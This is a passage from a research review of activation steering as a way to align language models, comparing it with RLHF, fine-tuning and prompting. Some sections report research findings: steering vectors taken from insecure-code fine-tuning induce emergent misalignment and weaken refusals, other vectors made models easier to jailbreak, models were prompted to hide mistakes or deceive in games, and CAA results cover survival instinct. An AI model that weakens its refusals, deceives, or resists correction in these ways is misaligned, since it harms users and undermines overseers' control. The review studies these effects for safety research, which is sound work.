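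The evidence from language models is similar. Meral and colleagues report that Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors with a reward for correct mathematics and matched or nearly matched full reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues closed most of the gap between a base model and a reasoning model by steering. A classifier decided when to add the vector for each reasoning behaviour, so the steering was not constant. Their paper's title, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, summarises their explanation.

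So few numbers may be enough partly because reinforcement learning provides so little information. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that it provides about one bit per answer, so a run with 320,000 answers provides at most 40 kilobytes. One vector for each layer of Llama 3 8B takes up about 262 kilobytes, which is more than enough room for that information. This doesn't guarantee that the vectors can use it, but it makes the results less surprising.

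These experiments used rewards for mathematics, text, objects and attractive pictures. None of them measured how far constant vectors can reproduce RLHF's effect on a language model's honesty or safety. Meral and colleagues also note that all their tuned models were trained with policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes PPO, and that they did not test preference optimization methods such as DPO.

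### The edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B

GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small language model raised scores by much more, without any gradient training. Wang and colleagues found the edit to be equivalent to input-dependent steering. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the experiment. They gave Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a Python environment and practice problems, and let it run the small model for up to 50 rounds.

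Qwen often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and 85 of its first 96 test answers reached the 32,768-token limit. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* calls the fault a known bug. Astra traced it to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write into the residual stream, and weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total.

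| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The share of answers that ended before the limit rose by 60 percentage points, while the share of correct answers on MATH-500 rose by 40. The increase in finished answers is enough to explain the whole improvement, even if the model became no better at mathematics.

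*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) provides a more direct test. Qwen can reason at length before answering, but users can switch this thinking mode off. With thinking off, the unedited model scored 41.0% on MATH-500. The MIT experiment used different settings, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but most of Astra's improvement seems to have been available by switching thinking off. With thinking still off, the model with Astra's edit scored 37.2%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

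The edit, which amounted to steering, also helped much less when answers had to be short. With thinking on and a limit of 8,000 tokens, it raised the score from 15.6% to 24.0%, while a different edit, trained by gradient descent, raised it to 48.0%. A smaller version of the trained edit took nine minutes to train on one A100, using 7,111 of the model's own answers. It hardly affected the direction that Astra had weakened, so there was more than one way to stop the loops.

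Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, attributes the small gain to the model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, which had no single local cause that an edit could remove. Gemma is also a third of Qwen's size, so it may have had little ability to bring out. The result fits both explanations.

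Further edits by Astra in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) help to separate them, because they use the same small Qwen model on different tests. On questions that Astra had not used while editing, the scores changed as follows:

- Instruction following rose by 36.7 points, from 21.4% to 58.1%.
- Mathematics rose by 29.5 points, from 8.4% to 37.8%.
- SciBench, a set of science problems, rose by 17.1 points.
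- GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 4.4 points.
- MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose by 0.9 points, from 34.2% to 35.1%.

The improvements were smallest on two tests that depend heavily on knowledge, as one would expect if the edits removed an obstacle without teaching the model anything. The larger Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, already scored 97.7% on the mathematics test, and Astra's edit lowered this to 97.4%. The same edit had raised the model's score on the practice problems by 30 points, so improving the score during the search did not guarantee improving it afterwards.

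In *Self-WSP* (2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B improved without a stronger model to supply the mathematics. It proposed edits to its own weights, using information that a program had prepared. One of the 24 models selected from these runs reached a test accuracy of 62.2%.

### Bringing out an ability and adding one

Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards what it can already compute. Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing weights can remove obstacles but may not create abilities. Both are versions of the hypothesis that steering brings out a model's existing abilities and does not add new ones.

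The hypothesis becomes circular if any improvement from steering counts as proof that the model already had the ability. A fair test needs separate evidence of the ability, such as success with a different prompt, setting or random seed. Qwen passes this test because it could solve 41% of the problems with thinking off. The vectors that imitate prompts pass by design, since the model already shows the behaviour when prompted.

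The image models pass a more demanding version of the test. Meral and colleagues selected 146 prompts on which the original model had failed to draw the right objects with three random seeds. With a fourth seed, it succeeded on 14.9% of them. The model tuned with reinforcement learning succeeded 64 percentage points more often, and the steering vectors recovered 97.7% of that gain. The original model could therefore draw at least some of these pictures, though rarely, but the 14.9% average doesn't show that it could draw all of them.

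To test steering on subjects FLUX.1-dev didn't know, Meral and colleagues invented six people and had other image models draw ten pictures of each. They fine-tuned a LoRA to teach the model each person, then fitted steering vectors to the result. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness, while a small LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors recovered 81% to 91%. On four public subjects, such as a toy cat, the vectors recovered 73% to 95% and the small LoRA 94% to 100%. The vectors reproduced a subject's general appearance but missed details such as the toy's painted face.

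This result counts against the strict form of the hypothesis. The original model had not been trained on images of the six people, yet constant vectors let it reproduce much of their likeness. This may be because the model could already draw many kinds of hair, faces and clothes, and the vectors selected a combination of them. The vectors fell short where the subject required details that no combination of existing features provided. Steering can therefore add some new information, but less than a LoRA of the same size. After reinforcement learning, however, a LoRA of that size had no detectable advantage over the vectors on any of the image models.

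If this pattern also holds for language models, steering's limits will matter more in comparisons with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning. Meral and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of answers that a language model already sometimes produces. A model fine-tuned on documents about a new law or product would instead have to learn facts that it could not piece together from what it already knew.

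Much of alignment seems to be more about bringing out abilities a model already has than adding new ones. A chat model can usually refuse a request or disagree with a user when instructed to, and the developer wants it to do so at the right times. But an activation vector may not bring out these behaviors in every situation where the developer wants them. In the experiments in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, steering with directions taken from fine-tuned weights often generalized further than activation steering.

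## Reliability and side effects

The scores so far are averages over many prompts. A steering vector can raise the average while shifting some answers in the wrong direction. For example, a steered model may refuse dangerous requests more often on average but comply with some that it used to refuse. Steering can also damage abilities the developer wanted to preserve.

### How often steering backfires

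Tan and colleagues computed CAA vectors for two chat models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using multiple-choice questions about an assistant's character and opinions. Braun (2025) describes the study in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering had the opposite effect to the one intended on a significant portion of the questions, partly because the models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training data was balanced. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models, so the difficulty seems to come more from the behaviour or its dataset than from the model.

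Tan and colleagues also added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The vectors had less effect on these prompts, and carried over best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. This is a problem for alignment, because developers need steering most when the model doesn't behave as intended.

Braun measured the problem in more detail on Llama 2 7B Chat. Each question had one answer that matched the behaviour, y⁺, and one that didn't, y⁻. If s is the score the model gives an answer and s′ is its score under steering, the effect of steering is:

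Δ = [s′(y⁺) − s′(y⁻)] − [s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)]

Suppose the intended answer scores 3 and the other answer scores 2 without steering, and both score 4 with it. The vector has raised the intended answer's score by 1 and the other's by 2, so Δ = 1 − 2 = −1 and steering has backfired.

For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed a steering vector as the difference in means from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 new questions. Steering pushed the answer the wrong way on about a third of all questions, with rates for individual behaviours ranging from 3% to 50%. Even among the six behaviours that responded best, the rate was roughly 10% to 23%.

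These figures show that a good average effect is a poor guide to how steering will affect any particular input. The count includes every push in the wrong direction, however small, and even a large push may not change which answer the model chooses, so it doesn't follow that steering changed a third of the answers for the worse.

### What predicts failure

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a steering vector will work. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each pair's difference. In the earlier politeness example, the two differences were (3, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), which average to the steering vector (2, 0, 1). Their cosine similarities with it are 0.94 and 0.77, so the directional agreement is about 0.86.

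The other is how well the vector separates the positive and negative examples. Braun takes each activation's position along the direction of the vector and computes:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((var⁺ + var⁻) / 2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples, and var⁺ and var⁻ are their variances. In the politeness example, the dot products with the vector are 9 and 7 for the polite activations and 2 and 4 for the rude ones. The averages are 8 and 3, both variances are 1, and d′ is 5. Suppose the polite values were 12 and 4 and the rude ones 7 and −1. The averages would be the same, but the two sets would overlap and d′ would be 1.25.

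Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of either measure were associated with larger effects and fewer reversals. A developer can compute both before generating any answers, so it takes little compute to identify behaviours for which steering is likely to work poorly.

Collecting more data would not have fixed the problem, because most vectors computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500 pairs. Even an accurate estimate of the average difference can be a poor fit for many individual inputs.

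Rewriting the training prompts didn't help much either. Braun tried seven formats, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but performed about equally well. Depending on the format, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions.

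Several of these formats greatly increased directional agreement without making steering more reliable. Agreement therefore seems useful for comparing behaviours when the prompt format stays the same, but a developer can't make a vector reliable simply by finding prompts that raise agreement. Braun attributes the unreliability to the model not representing the difficult behaviours along a single direction. This is plausible, but the experiments tested only difference-in-means vectors on one model, mostly at one layer and strength. They don't show how often a vector trained by gradient descent would backfire.

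### Whether the effect shrinks in larger models

In 2024, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, reported that CAA became less effective as models grew. They steered the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about refusing harmful requests, and fitted this curve to the largest effect in each model:

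y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives effects of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so nearly all of the decline is between 7 and 13 billion. It also has three adjustable numbers and only three models to fit, so a close fit is little evidence that the effect falls exponentially.

Ali and colleagues suspect that the additional computation in larger models weakens the vector's effect. They also found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at every model size. They suggest that RLHF had already pushed the models close to the maximum rate of refusal, leaving more room to reduce refusal than to increase it. This would make refusal an unusual behaviour to measure, and they say their explanation needs testing on other behaviours.

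Trained vectors don't show the same decline. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports AxBench scores for vectors trained with RePS of 0.756 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.892 on Gemma 2 9B and 0.947 on Qwen2.5-32B. These scores partly reflect the larger models' better writing, and the largest model was tested on only 100 concepts instead of 500. But they don't suggest that steering in general stops working as models grow, at least up to 32 billion parameters.

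### The trade-off with helpfulness

A steering vector that improves one behaviour usually disturbs others. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that, under certain assumptions, alignment increases linearly with steering strength while helpfulness, defined as the probability of answering general questions correctly, falls quadratically.

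Suppose the model chooses between an acceptable answer and a harmful one, and gives the acceptable answer with probability p. The vector separates the two kinds of answer, so each unit of strength raises the acceptable answer's score by m relative to the harmful one. For small α, the new probability is about:

p + αm · p(1 − p)

The gain is proportional to α.

Now take an unrelated question that the model answers correctly with probability q. The vector has nothing to do with this question, so it raises the scores of some wrong answers relative to the correct one and lowers others. Suppose wrong answers with half of the total probability of error rise by αs, and the other half fall by αs. Their combined weight is then multiplied by:

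(e^(αs) + e^(−αs)) / 2 ≈ 1 + α²s²/2

The terms proportional to α cancel, but the total weight of the wrong answers still grows, because the exponential function gives more to the answers that rise than it takes from those that fall. The new probability of a correct answer is about:

q − q(1 − q) · α²s²/2

The next table gives exact results for this simplified model when m and s are both 1, p starts at 50% and q starts at 80%.

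| Strength α | Gain in acceptable answers | Loss in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.5 | 12.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 1 | 23.1 points | 7.8 points |
| 2 | 38.1 points | 28.5 points |
| 4 | 48.2 points | 67.2 points |

When steering is weak, doubling its strength α roughly doubles the gain in alignment and quadruples the loss, but the loss starts out so small that weak steering does little harm. At large strengths, the gain levels off because almost every answer is already acceptable, while the loss keeps growing. The useful range is therefore at small strengths. Wolf and colleagues tested the theory by steering a model that had no alignment training towards harmless and non-racist behaviour, and alignment rose as they had predicted.

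But the useful range may be too narrow. If p starts at 1% instead of 50%, a strength of 1 raises the share of acceptable answers by only 1.7 points and still lowers helpfulness by 7.8 points. Small strengths work best on a model that already behaves well much of the time, which fits Tan and colleagues' findings.

For the loss to be quadratic, the vector's effects on unrelated questions must also be roughly random. A vector against sycophancy might make a model more inclined to disagree with everyone. The vector would then push the model away from the correct answer whenever the user is right, and the loss would be proportional to α even at small strengths.

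*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post by several researchers who had tested steering, says that steering vectors consistently degraded the model's performance in their work, often severely. It adds that many papers on steering either didn't measure this loss or measured it in ways that understated it. To detect the loss, the post recommends running short versions of standard benchmarks with steering on and checking how well the steered model predicts high-quality text.

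### Directions that change their meaning

The trade-off calculation assumes that pushing harder along a direction produces more of the same behaviour, but Hewitt trained a single direction that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also presents two vectors whose sum has an effect unrelated to either, so adding two directions doesn't always combine their meanings.

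Hewitt concludes that researchers should not rely on the linear representation hypothesis for interpretability or safety. He thinks they should expect a model to process any intervention in a complicated way, and focus on strong evaluations. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly and that steering by addition often works, but he objects to treating this as a general rule. He invites critics who call his trained vectors unnatural to define "natural" in a way that excludes them, and allows that such a definition may exist.

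If a steering method varies its strength from token to token, developers have to test the whole range of strengths it will apply, not just one.

### Vectors that make a model less safe

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect:

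1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on insecure code, using LoRA.
2. Run both copies on the same 6,000 programming requests and record their activations.
3. Subtract the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's at each layer.
4. Add the result to the original model at a strength of 3, at a few selected layers, while it reads the prompt and writes the first few tokens.

They then gave the models harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged both harmful and coherent.

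| Model | Unchanged | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all six models, and the same was true on a second benchmark. The steered models' harmful answers also contained less irrelevant code, which would make the answers more usable.

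But the comparison gives steering an advantage, since a strength of 3 triples the average change that fine-tuning made at those layers. In a separate series on Qwen3.5-27B, steering at a strength of 1 produced harmful answers to 0.3% of the requests. The rate peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where only 4 of the model's 313 answers passed the coherence test. A low rate of harmful answers under strong steering can therefore result from incoherence rather than safety.

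The benchmarks are also narrower than the paper's title suggests. They consist of direct requests for harmful help, so a steered model could score badly only because the vector stops it from refusing. Earlier work on emergent misalignment asked open-ended questions on subjects such as power and society, and found models that gave disturbing answers while still refusing many harmful requests. The results are clear evidence that a vector from a narrow task can weaken refusals across many subjects, but weaker evidence that it gives the model generally bad aims.

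Vectors taken from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the danger in this experiment came from the bad examples, which a developer would not normally use to build a vector. The earlier studies that Cao and colleagues cite are more worrying for ordinary use. In one, vectors meant to reduce needless refusals or produce a particular output format made models easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training). In another, even steering in random directions could weaken refusals. A developer who adds a vector for a harmless purpose should therefore retest the model's refusals.

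### Steering only the tokens that need it

One way to reduce side effects is to leave a token's activation unchanged if it already looks right. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) introduces two methods that do this. Both use a classifier trained to distinguish activations from honest and dishonest answers, which provides a unit vector v and a threshold t. They change an activation h only if its position along v, ρ = v·h, is below t.

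The target method moves each of these activations to a fixed point among the honest examples. The mirror method reflects the activation across the threshold:

h′ = h + 2α(t − ρ)v

Suppose t is 5, the target is 8 and α is 1. A token at 3 moves to 8 under the target method and 7 under the mirror method. A token at 4.9 also moves to 8 under the target method, but only to 5.1 under the mirror method. Neither method changes a token at 6.

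Herbster and colleagues built their honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and a system prompt told it to admit or hide it. With the dishonest prompt in place, steering brought Llama-3.3-70B's honesty to roughly 62 to 77 out of 100, according to a language model judge, with coherence between 87 and 89. The mirror method preserved abilities best. Adding a constant vector also restored honesty, but it lowered scores on three general benchmarks and made the model repeat itself more in long conversations.

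Llama lost some ability under honesty steering with the target method, but Qwen3.6-27B did not. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to Llama's activations on ordinary text, which fell around or below the honesty threshold. This affects the target method more because that method gives a borderline token a large push, as the numerical example shows.

The next experiments used the same honesty direction in situations it wasn't built for. The MASK benchmark tests whether models lie under pressure. In the game Among Us, two impostors have to deceive the other players, called crewmates. Only the impostors were steered. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B.

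| Test | No steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us games won by the crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Honesty score on MASK after fine-tuning on risky financial advice | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

In the last row, fine-tuning had caused emergent misalignment and lowered the model's score from 56.3%. A direction from the original model still worked on the fine-tuned one, so this fine-tuning had only slightly changed how the model represents honesty. The improvements on MASK and in Among Us also appeared on Qwen3.6-27B.

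A fourth test, AuditBench, measures how well an AI agent can discover behaviours that a model has been trained to hide. The agent found about 80% to 90% of them with these steering methods, compared with about 40% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool.

These are some of the strongest results for steering on a behaviour that matters for alignment, and they come from a fairly large model. The Among Us result is harder to interpret, because impostors would also lose more often if steering made them worse at the game. The target method had the larger effect, but it also damaged Llama's abilities more. Herbster and colleagues report these four tests only for their two new methods, so the results don't show whether constant steering would have generalized as well. They warn that one direction may not cover every kind of misbehaviour, and that steering one trait often changes others.

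### Steering only the prompt

Bao and colleagues reduce side effects by steering only the user's prompt, as ReFT does, and only a few of its tokens, usually the first two and last two. Training sets each vector's direction and strength together, so the developer doesn't have to search for the strength separately.

On AxBench, this method scored 0.803 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.905 on Gemma 2 9B and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B. It scored higher than a vector trained with RePS and applied to every token, and higher than prompting on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-32B.

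The difference in side effects was much larger. Bao and colleagues steered the models towards an unrelated concept while the models solved school mathematics problems from a short version of GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved. Both kinds of vector had the same training objective.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
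| Prompting | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Steering every token | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Steering four prompt tokens | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |

Steering every token almost eliminated the models' ability to do school mathematics. Steering only four tokens still lowered their scores by 18 to 29 points, while prompting lowered them by 4 to 18. Some loss is natural when a model has to bring an irrelevant subject into its solutions, but the smaller losses from prompting show that most of the damage from steering was avoidable.

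Steering so few tokens also has drawbacks. On the mathematics prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long, the prompt-only vector expressed its concept less successfully than the vector on every token in the two Gemma models. Only Qwen did better with four tokens. When Bao and colleagues added instructions to suppress the concept, full-strength steering of every token was the most robust to them, and prompting was the least. Reducing the strength to 80% or 50% did not remove this trade-off between robustness and ability.

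A safety measure has to withstand users who try to defeat it, so a developer could not choose a method based on side effects alone. These tests also used topics for the model to write about, so they don't show whether steering four tokens would keep a model honest through a long conversation. Herbster and colleagues tested honesty in long conversations, but only for methods that act throughout the answer.

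### The side effects of training

Fine-tuning and RLHF also have serious side effects. Herbster and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the data is harmless, and that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. In the insecure-code experiments, fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate of harmful answers from zero to 19.8%. If the reward in RLHF is slightly wrong, the model learns to satisfy the reward instead of the developer's intention. Even with a correct reward, it can learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere.

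A developer can switch steering off and recover the original model exactly. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* notes that steering may also avoid catastrophic forgetting because it leaves the weights unchanged. However, the mathematics results show that a model can lose most of an ability while steering is on, and a developer who does not notice the loss will not know to reverse it.

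There is less evidence on which method is more reliable from one input to the next. Braun found that steering backfires on about a third of questions but did not measure fine-tuning or RLHF, so there is no comparable figure for either. Fine-tuning can also fail, as it did in one of the sycophancy runs in the CAA experiments. A fair comparison would give steering and fine-tuning the same examples, adjust both to have the same average effect, and count how often each pushes an individual answer the wrong way.

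## Combining steering with other alignment methods

If developers use steering mainly to supplement RLHF and fine-tuning, its value depends on how much it adds to them. "Can be combined" covers four different practices:

- steering a model that a prompt, fine-tuning or RLHF has already changed
- steering during training, so that the vector affects what the weights learn
- using steering to produce rewards or sample answers for reinforcement learning
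- applying several steering vectors at once

Suppose one method alone raises a score by 10 points and another alone raises it by 6. Their gains add if the two together raise it by about 16 points. They overlap if the total is clearly less than 16 but at least 10. If the total is below 10, the methods conflict, and the developer would get a higher score by using the first one alone. Some gains overlap only because the score is near its maximum and can't rise much further.

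### Steering a prompted or trained model

Rimsky and colleagues steered Llama 2 Chat, which had already gone through RLHF, so their results show that steering can still work after RLHF. They also computed vectors on the base model, which had no RLHF, and added them to the chat model. The vectors kept much of their effect, especially between layers 10 and 15. This suggests that RLHF changed these layers' representations relatively little, which may be why steering still works. But the experiments didn't measure how much RLHF itself had changed the behaviours, so they can't show whether the gains from RLHF and steering are additive.

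The tests with prompts are more informative. Rimsky and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter model a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) for or against each of seven behaviours, with and without a steering vector. The table shows the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour when the prompt and the vector both push in the direction a developer would normally want.

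| Behaviour and desired change | Neither | Prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, more | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Refusal, more | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Coordination with other AIs, less | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hallucination, less | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Myopia, less | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Survival instinct, less | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
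| Sycophancy, less | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Only corrigibility clearly benefited from combining steering with prompting. For the five behaviours to be reduced, the combination came within 0.02 of the better single method, even though the probabilities could still have fallen further. For refusal, the prompt alone did slightly better than the combination.

Steering added more when both methods pushed towards an unwanted behaviour. For survival instinct, the probability rose from 0.35 to 0.52 with the prompt alone, 0.63 with the vector alone and 0.78 with both, so the combined gain was nearly the sum of the separate gains. Rimsky and colleagues correctly conclude that steering adds to the effect of prompting for most behaviours, but a developer trying to reduce a behaviour could usually have done about as well with the vector alone.

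Steering has similar results when added to fine-tuning. Rimsky and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions and used GPT-4 to score its free-form answers out of 10 for each behaviour.

| Behaviour and desired change | Neither | Fine-tuning | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, more | 2.82 | 6.49 | 4.70 | 7.28 |
| Refusal, more | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.62 | 4.42 |
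| Coordination with other AIs, less | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Hallucination, less | 3.28 | 3.96 | 2.60 | 3.02 |
| Myopia, less | 1.65 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Survival instinct, less | 4.75 | 0.00 | 4.28 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy, less | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The paper reports that adding steering to fine-tuning had a further effect, in both directions, on three behaviours: corrigibility, hallucination and myopia. Compared with steering alone, the combination did better on corrigibility and equally well on myopia. It did worse on hallucination because fine-tuning against hallucination had made the free-form answers worse. There was again a conflict on refusal. Rimsky and colleagues did not optimize the fine-tuning settings, and they acknowledge that steering could add less if the fine-tuning were better.

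### The dispute over stacking

Turner had predicted that the gains from steering would add to those from fine-tuning, and the equal-data sycophancy test gave some support for this. Fine-tuning and steering towards sycophancy together raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 24.5 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. When both were used to reduce sycophancy, the rates were too close to zero to show whether the gains add.

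The final CAA paper did not reproduce the large combined effect. After fine-tuning towards sycophancy, the model scored 0.00 for sycophancy in its free-form answers, with or without the steering vector. Rimsky and colleagues describe this as a failure of the multiple-choice training to generalize to free-form answers. Since fine-tuning produced no gain, the result can't show whether gains from fine-tuning and steering would add. The two experiments therefore provide very little support for the claim that they do.

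One critic asked what steering could add to well-executed RLHF. If developers keep collecting human judgements and training on them, the model's typical answers should already look good to the people judging them. Another method can then help only by producing good answers that reinforcement learning fails to find, or by correcting for mistakes in the human judgements. Steering might do the first by needing fewer examples, and the second by generalising from easy cases, which people can judge correctly, to hard ones. The CAA experiments tested neither possibility against RLHF aimed at the same behaviours.

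### Painless Activation Steering

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, tested combinations on more tasks. Their method builds steering vectors automatically from any set of questions with known answers:

1. Run the model on the training questions and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Pair each of these questions with the correct answer and with the model's own wrong answer. For example, "What is the capital of France?" could appear once with "Paris" and once with "London".
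3. Compute the difference in means between the two sets.
4. Choose the layer and strength that work best on separate validation questions.

This is one of three versions, which differ in the questions and answers they use. Cui and Chen tested them on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 18 tasks: ten on social bias, three on moral judgements, two on alignment (TruthfulQA and sycophancy) and three on knowledge or reasoning. All three versions improved accuracy on all 15 bias, morality and alignment tasks. The best average gains were 10.1 percentage points on bias, 5.2 on morality and 34.8 on alignment.

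On the knowledge and reasoning tasks, the method improved a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 but had little or no consistent effect on the other two models. Cui and Chen conclude that the method can change behaviour but cannot replace training for tasks that depend on knowledge or reasoning.

To test the method on top of prompting, they put ten worked examples in the prompt, taken from questions the model had got wrong. They then computed new vectors from the errors it still made. Adding steering raised accuracy over the examples alone by up to 3.2 points on bias, 4.3 on morality and 18.1 on alignment. Except on morality, these gains are much smaller than the gains from steering without the examples, so the examples and the vectors seem to have corrected many of the same errors.

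The evidence on fine-tuning is much narrower. Cui and Chen tested one model, Vicuna-7B, on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and compared it with a public version that someone else had fine-tuned for that benchmark. Fine-tuning alone improved accuracy by 9 points, while steering the original model improved it by 22. Steering the fine-tuned model produced a large gain, which the paper gives as 27 points.

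But Cui and Chen found no statistically detectable difference between the fine-tuned model and the original once both were steered. Fine-tuning therefore added nothing measurable to steering, even though steering improved the fine-tuned model. The effects of the two methods overlapped strongly, although better fine-tuning might have contributed more.

The steering that produced the large improvements on the alignment tasks also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 21 points with the sycophancy vectors and 13 with the TruthfulQA vectors. Cui and Chen attribute this to very high steering strengths, up to 32 for sycophancy. Limiting the strength to 5 reduced the average loss to 9 points, and they recommend a strength of about 1. A developer who followed that advice might not get the full 34.8-point gain on alignment.

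Across these experiments, adding steering to a prompt or to fine-tuning usually improves on that method alone, but the gains from the two methods mostly overlap. The combined gain comes closest to the sum of the separate gains when the first method leaves many errors uncorrected.

The order in which a developer applies the methods can also matter. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested whether steering stored in a model's weights survives later fine-tuning. Across five models and two steered behaviours, the weight changes persisted, but in some runs the behaviour still reverted. The steered behaviour weakened more when the training pushed harder against it. A developer who steers first should therefore retest the behaviour after any later training, rather than only check that the edit is still in the weights.

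### Preventative steering

Fine-tuning data can teach a model an unwanted trait along with the intended task. For example, a customer service dataset might contain a lot of flattery. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed preventative steering, which adds the trait's persona vector during fine-tuning to try to stop the weights from learning the trait.

To see why this could help, suppose training on the data would shift the model by 5 units along its sycophancy direction. If the developer adds 3 units of the sycophancy vector during training, the weights need to learn only the other 2 to fit the data. When the developer removes the vector after training, the model is shifted by 2 units instead of 5.

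*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) computes the vector as a difference in means from a language model's written answers. The model was instructed to show the trait or its opposite, and a second model filtered the answers.

Preventative steering gives only partial protection. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers. Without steering, this raised the models' trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The next table shows the scores after fine-tuning with preventative steering at a strength of 3, the highest they tested.

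| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Only the sycophancy score for Llama fell into the range of the original models. The method did little harm to other abilities. Coherence stayed the same or rose slightly, and MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed. Each result comes from a single training run. Tang and colleagues estimated the layer for the largest model from the smaller one, so a better choice of layer might have improved the largest model's results.

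Preventative steering against hallucination also had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had made all three models comply with more harmful requests. Steering at a strength of 3 lowered the success rate of attacks on the HarmBench benchmark by 39 to 85 points. On another benchmark, however, the two Qwen models still complied with about 25% to 43% of unsafe requests at higher steering strengths.

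Tang and colleagues think steering may have largely counteracted the damage from the fine-tuning data. But steering can weaken safety behaviour that a model learned in training, so they recommend checking for this with several safety benchmarks.

Preventative steering also requires the developer to know which trait the data might teach, since the vector has to exist before training starts. It reduces one harm from fine-tuning, but it rarely eliminated that harm in these tests.

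### Training the weights and the steering together

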